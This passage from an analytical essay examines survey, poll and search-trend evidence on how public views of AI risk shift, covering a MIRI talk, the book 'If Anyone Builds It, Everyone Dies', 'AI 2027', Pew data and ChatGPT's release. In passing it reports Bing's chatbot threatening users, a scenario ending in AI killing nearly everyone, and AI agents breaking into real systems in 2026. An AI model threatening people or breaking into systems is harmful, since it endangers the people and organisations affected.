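| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

(One other person had heard nothing before and moved up.)

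This pattern is mild evidence that the arguments themselves persuaded people, since someone who has already heard an argument has less reason to change their mind on hearing it again. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who found the talk startling might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

Kestin and Soares put the evidence for an upward shift among the newcomers at 512 to 1. Nine of those 15 people changed their answer, all upward. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. If everyone who changed their answer was certain to move up, the chance would be 1, so the ratio is 512 to 1. The two experts who moved down give a ratio of only 4 to 1, which is too weak to support any conclusion about experts. These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence,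 because the researchers chose the competing theory to fit answers they had already seen. The ratios also don't show whether people were persuaded by a good argument, influenced by the mood of the room or trying to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

The audience was also unusually worried before Soares spoke. Its median answer was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The talk therefore mostly made worried people somewhat more worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left early because the talk annoyed them, the results overstate its effect.

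After the hour-long talk, people were more confident in their estimates, with the largest rise (0.8 points on a five-point scale) among those who had heard only a little about the subject before. The survey didn't test understanding, so these newcomers may have gained good reasons for their confidence or just a vivid impression from one speaker. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up survey, and the speaker co-wrote it.

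### Seventy thousand visitors to science centres

A British programme reached far more people and had roughly the opposite aim: to help people become more confident about understanding AI and see how it could benefit them. The public body that funds British research paid for it. The Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national ‘Demystifying AI’ programme* (2026) describes activities that 15 organisations ran for 70,021 people between January and April 2026. In Newcastle, visitors looked for bias in AI images, and in Bristol they explored a large textile map of the city that revealed hidden uses of AI.

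Only three centres shared before-and-after results. Beforehand, 32% of the people surveyed couldn't see how AI was relevant to the public benefit or to their own family or community. Afterwards, 11% disagreed with statements that it could benefit them or the public, and 68% agreed. That is a fall of 21 percentage points, or about two-thirds, though the association calls it a 21% decrease. The announcement doesn't give the number of people surveyed, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. The 70,021 figure counts participants and doesn't measure what they learned.

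The Harvard survey measured views of AI's dangers, the science centres measured views of its benefits, and in both cases people's views moved in the direction the organisers hoped for. Both changes may be real, because a person can come to see more danger and more benefit in AI. But to show whether people came away with an accurate picture of AI, surveys would have to cover dangers and benefits at every event and include some questions with right and wrong answers.

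The staff's observations are more informative than the percentages. Staff had expected visitors to care most about everyday AI, but many were more interested in how scientists use it. One teacher reported that pupils kept discussing AI in war back at school. This suggests that some people will become interested in uses of AI well beyond chatbots if somebody is there to answer questions.

### A bestseller

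*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. MIRI had spent the previous year and a half building a team to address the public. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team had two people at the start of 2024 and struggled to explain upsetting technical ideas to readers new to them. By that spring, its manager had concluded that disagreements among MIRI's staff about how audiences think were delaying publication. The team tried services that test messages quickly, and the manager had long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe describes the results as hypotheses that still needed testing.

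Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. A commercial publisher released it, and famous people recommended it. On release day, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions, and possibly free copies and help finding a discussion leader. The authors gave many interviews, and a long online supplement answered objections.

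According to the publisher's description on Libby, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an instant New York Times bestseller and one of the best books of 2025 in the view of the New Yorker and the Guardian. A book can therefore warn bluntly of extinction and still find readers and favourable critics. Bestseller status doesn't show how many buyers finished the book or already agreed with its title.

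Reviewers who know the field were divided. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objects that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story MIRI's circle worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, before today's AI systems existed. She thinks the move to systems trained on human writing should have changed the argument more than it did. MIRI's staff reply that the argument never depended on a particular technology, and that not understanding how trained systems work makes the danger worse. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Book Review* that he once asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups with better-connected people, and MIRI answered, "moral clarity". A book with that quality is easy for general readers to follow, but they can't easily tell from it how many specialists disagree.

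MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that strangers seemed more aware of the issue. It also said it was too early to judge the book's effect, and at the end of 2025 it still wanted to hire somebody to measure which messages work. The Harvard survey, which covers one evening, is the closest thing to a measurement of the campaign.

### A scenario with dates

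Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Lifland and other forecasters, and Alexander helped make it readable. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control, but only a few of them hold it.

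Dates make an argument concrete enough for readers to see which step seems implausible and to check the early steps before the disastrous ones are due. Critics had asked this of MIRI, whose case for doom has few steps that anyone can check along the way. But the title contains a year, and most people will treat it as the prediction.

AI 2027 later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the group's single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the median is 2029. In late 2025 the group published a new model with later dates for the full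 automation of programming.

Revising a forecast in public and giving reasons is good practice, but *AI 2027*'s authors couldn't revise its title. Someone who knows only the title may decide in January 2028 that the whole argument failed, even if events are running a year or two behind the story. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *AI 2027* won media attention. They think it felt unrealistic to people who underestimate exponential growth, but this is a guess because they don't measure what readers thought.

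### Looking for an effect in a daily poll

A daily survey offers a rough way to check whether the book or the scenario changed the wider public's views. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a system that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". (This is Jason Jones, a sociologist, not the essayist who wrote about crying wolf.) By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

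On a scale from −3 to +3, support averaged 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. In Jones's fit of two straight lines to the data, support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year. The fall began about five months before MIRI's book came out, so the book can't have started it.

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, 15 days before the estimated turning point, but the timing is weak evidence that the scenario caused the turn. The estimate has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn could plausibly have come at any time from mid-March to late May. The American president also announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, which frightened people about the economy. If support actually curved gently downwards, fitting two straight lines would still produce a turning point, but its date would mean little. The reasons people gave don't point to the scenario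 either, since the odds that they mentioned water and electricity rose more than sixfold each year.

The people in this survey come from a website that pays them to answer questions, so they don't perfectly represent the country. But the data are public, and anyone who runs a campaign could use them to look for an effect, though few campaigns are likely to be big enough to have a measurable one.

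### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT is the best test of whether people learn about AI from working systems, because opinion polls exist from before and after its release on 30 November 2022. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks the answers down by age. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

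| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The December 2022 survey can serve as a baseline because it began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried it. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months and has barely changed since. The surveys before and after this rise used identical wording. The 2021 survey worded the question slightly differently, and the policy analyst Daniel Castro told TechNewsWorld that people asked about AI that year "were thinking about very different technologies".

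Personal use of ChatGPT can't explain much of that jump. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that in July 2023, 27% of Americans had heard nothing about ChatGPT, and most of those who had heard of it hadn't used it. It also reports that the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, while overall concern has stayed flat. If using a chatbot made people worried, concern should have kept rising as use spread. News coverage fits the timing better, since the number of articles about AI rose sixfold within months of ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT caused much of that coverage, so the working system may have mattered mainly because it gave reporters something to write about.

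Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that between December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of people who were mostly concerned about AI rose from 31% to 47% among those who had heard a lot about it, and by 19 percentage points among those who had heard a little. So the rise in concern also wasn't simply a result of people hearing about AI for the first time.

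Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults use AI the most, so their experience with it may have made them more concerned. They may also be worried about finding their first jobs. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its estimates for age groups are less precise than those for all adults.

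A Swiss study found a similar change on more specific questions. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023. They asked whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. The share of answers that called this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

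None of the seven decisions involved a chatbot, so people who had read about ChatGPT or tried it apparently became warier of quite different systems. Acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education. But the researchers had told everyone to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet, so the results don't show what people thought about AGI. Swiss news coverage of AI also grew sharply over the period, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT itself from the effect of the publicity.

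In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points between December 2022 and summer 2023, while the share who were mostly concerned about it rose by 14. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that awareness was still rising in 2025, by seven points in a year, although concern had levelled off. In March 2023, months after ChatGPT became famous among journalists, 42% of Americans had heard nothing about it. By early 2025, that share had fallen to 20%.

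There is much less evidence on understanding. The Danish and Wisconsin quizzes both date from after the release, so they have no earlier results for comparison. The nearest substitute is *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which asked Americans in 2021 and 2023 to rate how far AI has various mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers changed little, although millions of people talked to a machine for the first time in that period. The average rating rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for analytical thinking and from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings. The share who thought that some existing AI was sentient didn't change significantly, and was 19% in 2023.

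Other data from these years are easy to misread. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that people tweeted more about AI after ChatGPT's release and that the tone of their tweets changed abruptly. But the change in tone came mainly from posts about cryptocurrency, whose promoters had begun to use the word "AI". Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who see AI mainly as a risk to their quality of life rose from about 33% to 49%. It attributes this to people learning more about AI, which the surveys didn't measure. The page also dates the first survey to both 2020 and August 2023, so it isn't clear whether that survey came before or after ChatGPT's release.

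### Bing, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot had threatened users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. This was close to the demonstration some people had hoped for, because a working system had misbehaved in public without anyone staging it.

The evidence that it changed minds is anecdotal. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from that spring, welcomes such scares as an opportunity for people who work on AI safety and names two sceptics who had become more worried. One is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. His new worry was about companies rather than machines with goals of their own. He still doubted that the models were really intelligent, but he was alarmed by how fast OpenAI and Microsoft had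 released them and how this had pushed Google to hurry too.

The other is Russ Roberts, who hosts an economics podcast. According to the post, he had been highly sceptical and seemed "pretty much won over" after an interview with the writer Erik Hoel, who explained the risks gently and clearly. Roberts is therefore a better example of someone persuaded by an explanation than by a scare, though the scare may have made him willing to listen. The post's writer admits they did no systematic review, and two well-known podcast guests and hosts aren't representative of the public.

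Concern about AI rose 14 points between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, but the polls can't show whether the Bing episode contributed. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement all came in the same period, and any of them could also have contributed.

### Incidents and what people searched for

Search data are available week by week, so they are easier to match to events. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare searches for "AI extinction", "AI regulation" and "AI suicide" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but remained very low, and the British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025,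 when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to harms they can imagine happening in their family. The timing supports this, but their charts contain two counterexamples. News of a Belgian man's suicide in 2023 and of a 14-year-old Floridian's in 2024 also led to peaks in searches for "AI suicide", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero both times. Something else must have been different in August 2025. By then many more people used chatbots, and the product involved was the most famous chatbot. It was also the start of the American school year, when students begin looking up essay topics.

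Search data miss a great deal. Google Trends reports each term's share of all searches, scaled so that the highest point in the comparison is 100, rather than the number of people who searched. If "AI suicide" reaches 100 in one week, a term with one two-hundredth as many searches will appear close to zero, even if thousands of people typed it. Exact wording matters too, because someone frightened by an extinction warning might search for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us". People who read a full article, or already know the subject, may not search at all. And a search for "AI regulation" could come from a worried parent, a lobbyist or an investor. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

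The events of 2026 should be a better test, because AI agents broke into real systems and AI solved famous problems in mathematics. But Pew last asked its question in June, when 52% were mostly concerned. That figure can't reflect these events, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the Medicare breach and the most celebrated proofs became public in the autumn. Gallup's autumn lists of the country's most important problems are more recent, but they show how people rank AI, not how much they worry about it.

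There is also some reason to think the mathematics had little effect on most people. Anyone could try ChatGPT and form an opinion, but very few people can read a proof and judge how impressive it is. The rest have to rely on experts and headlines, as people did with the perceptron.

The daily survey may show sooner than Pew's next round whether the autumn's events changed opinion. In June, Jones extended the downward trend and predicted that average support for developing AI would be +0.01 in December 2026, almost exactly neutral. Support should be clearly below that if the autumn's incidents turned people against AI, and above it if the mathematics impressed people more than the incidents frightened them.
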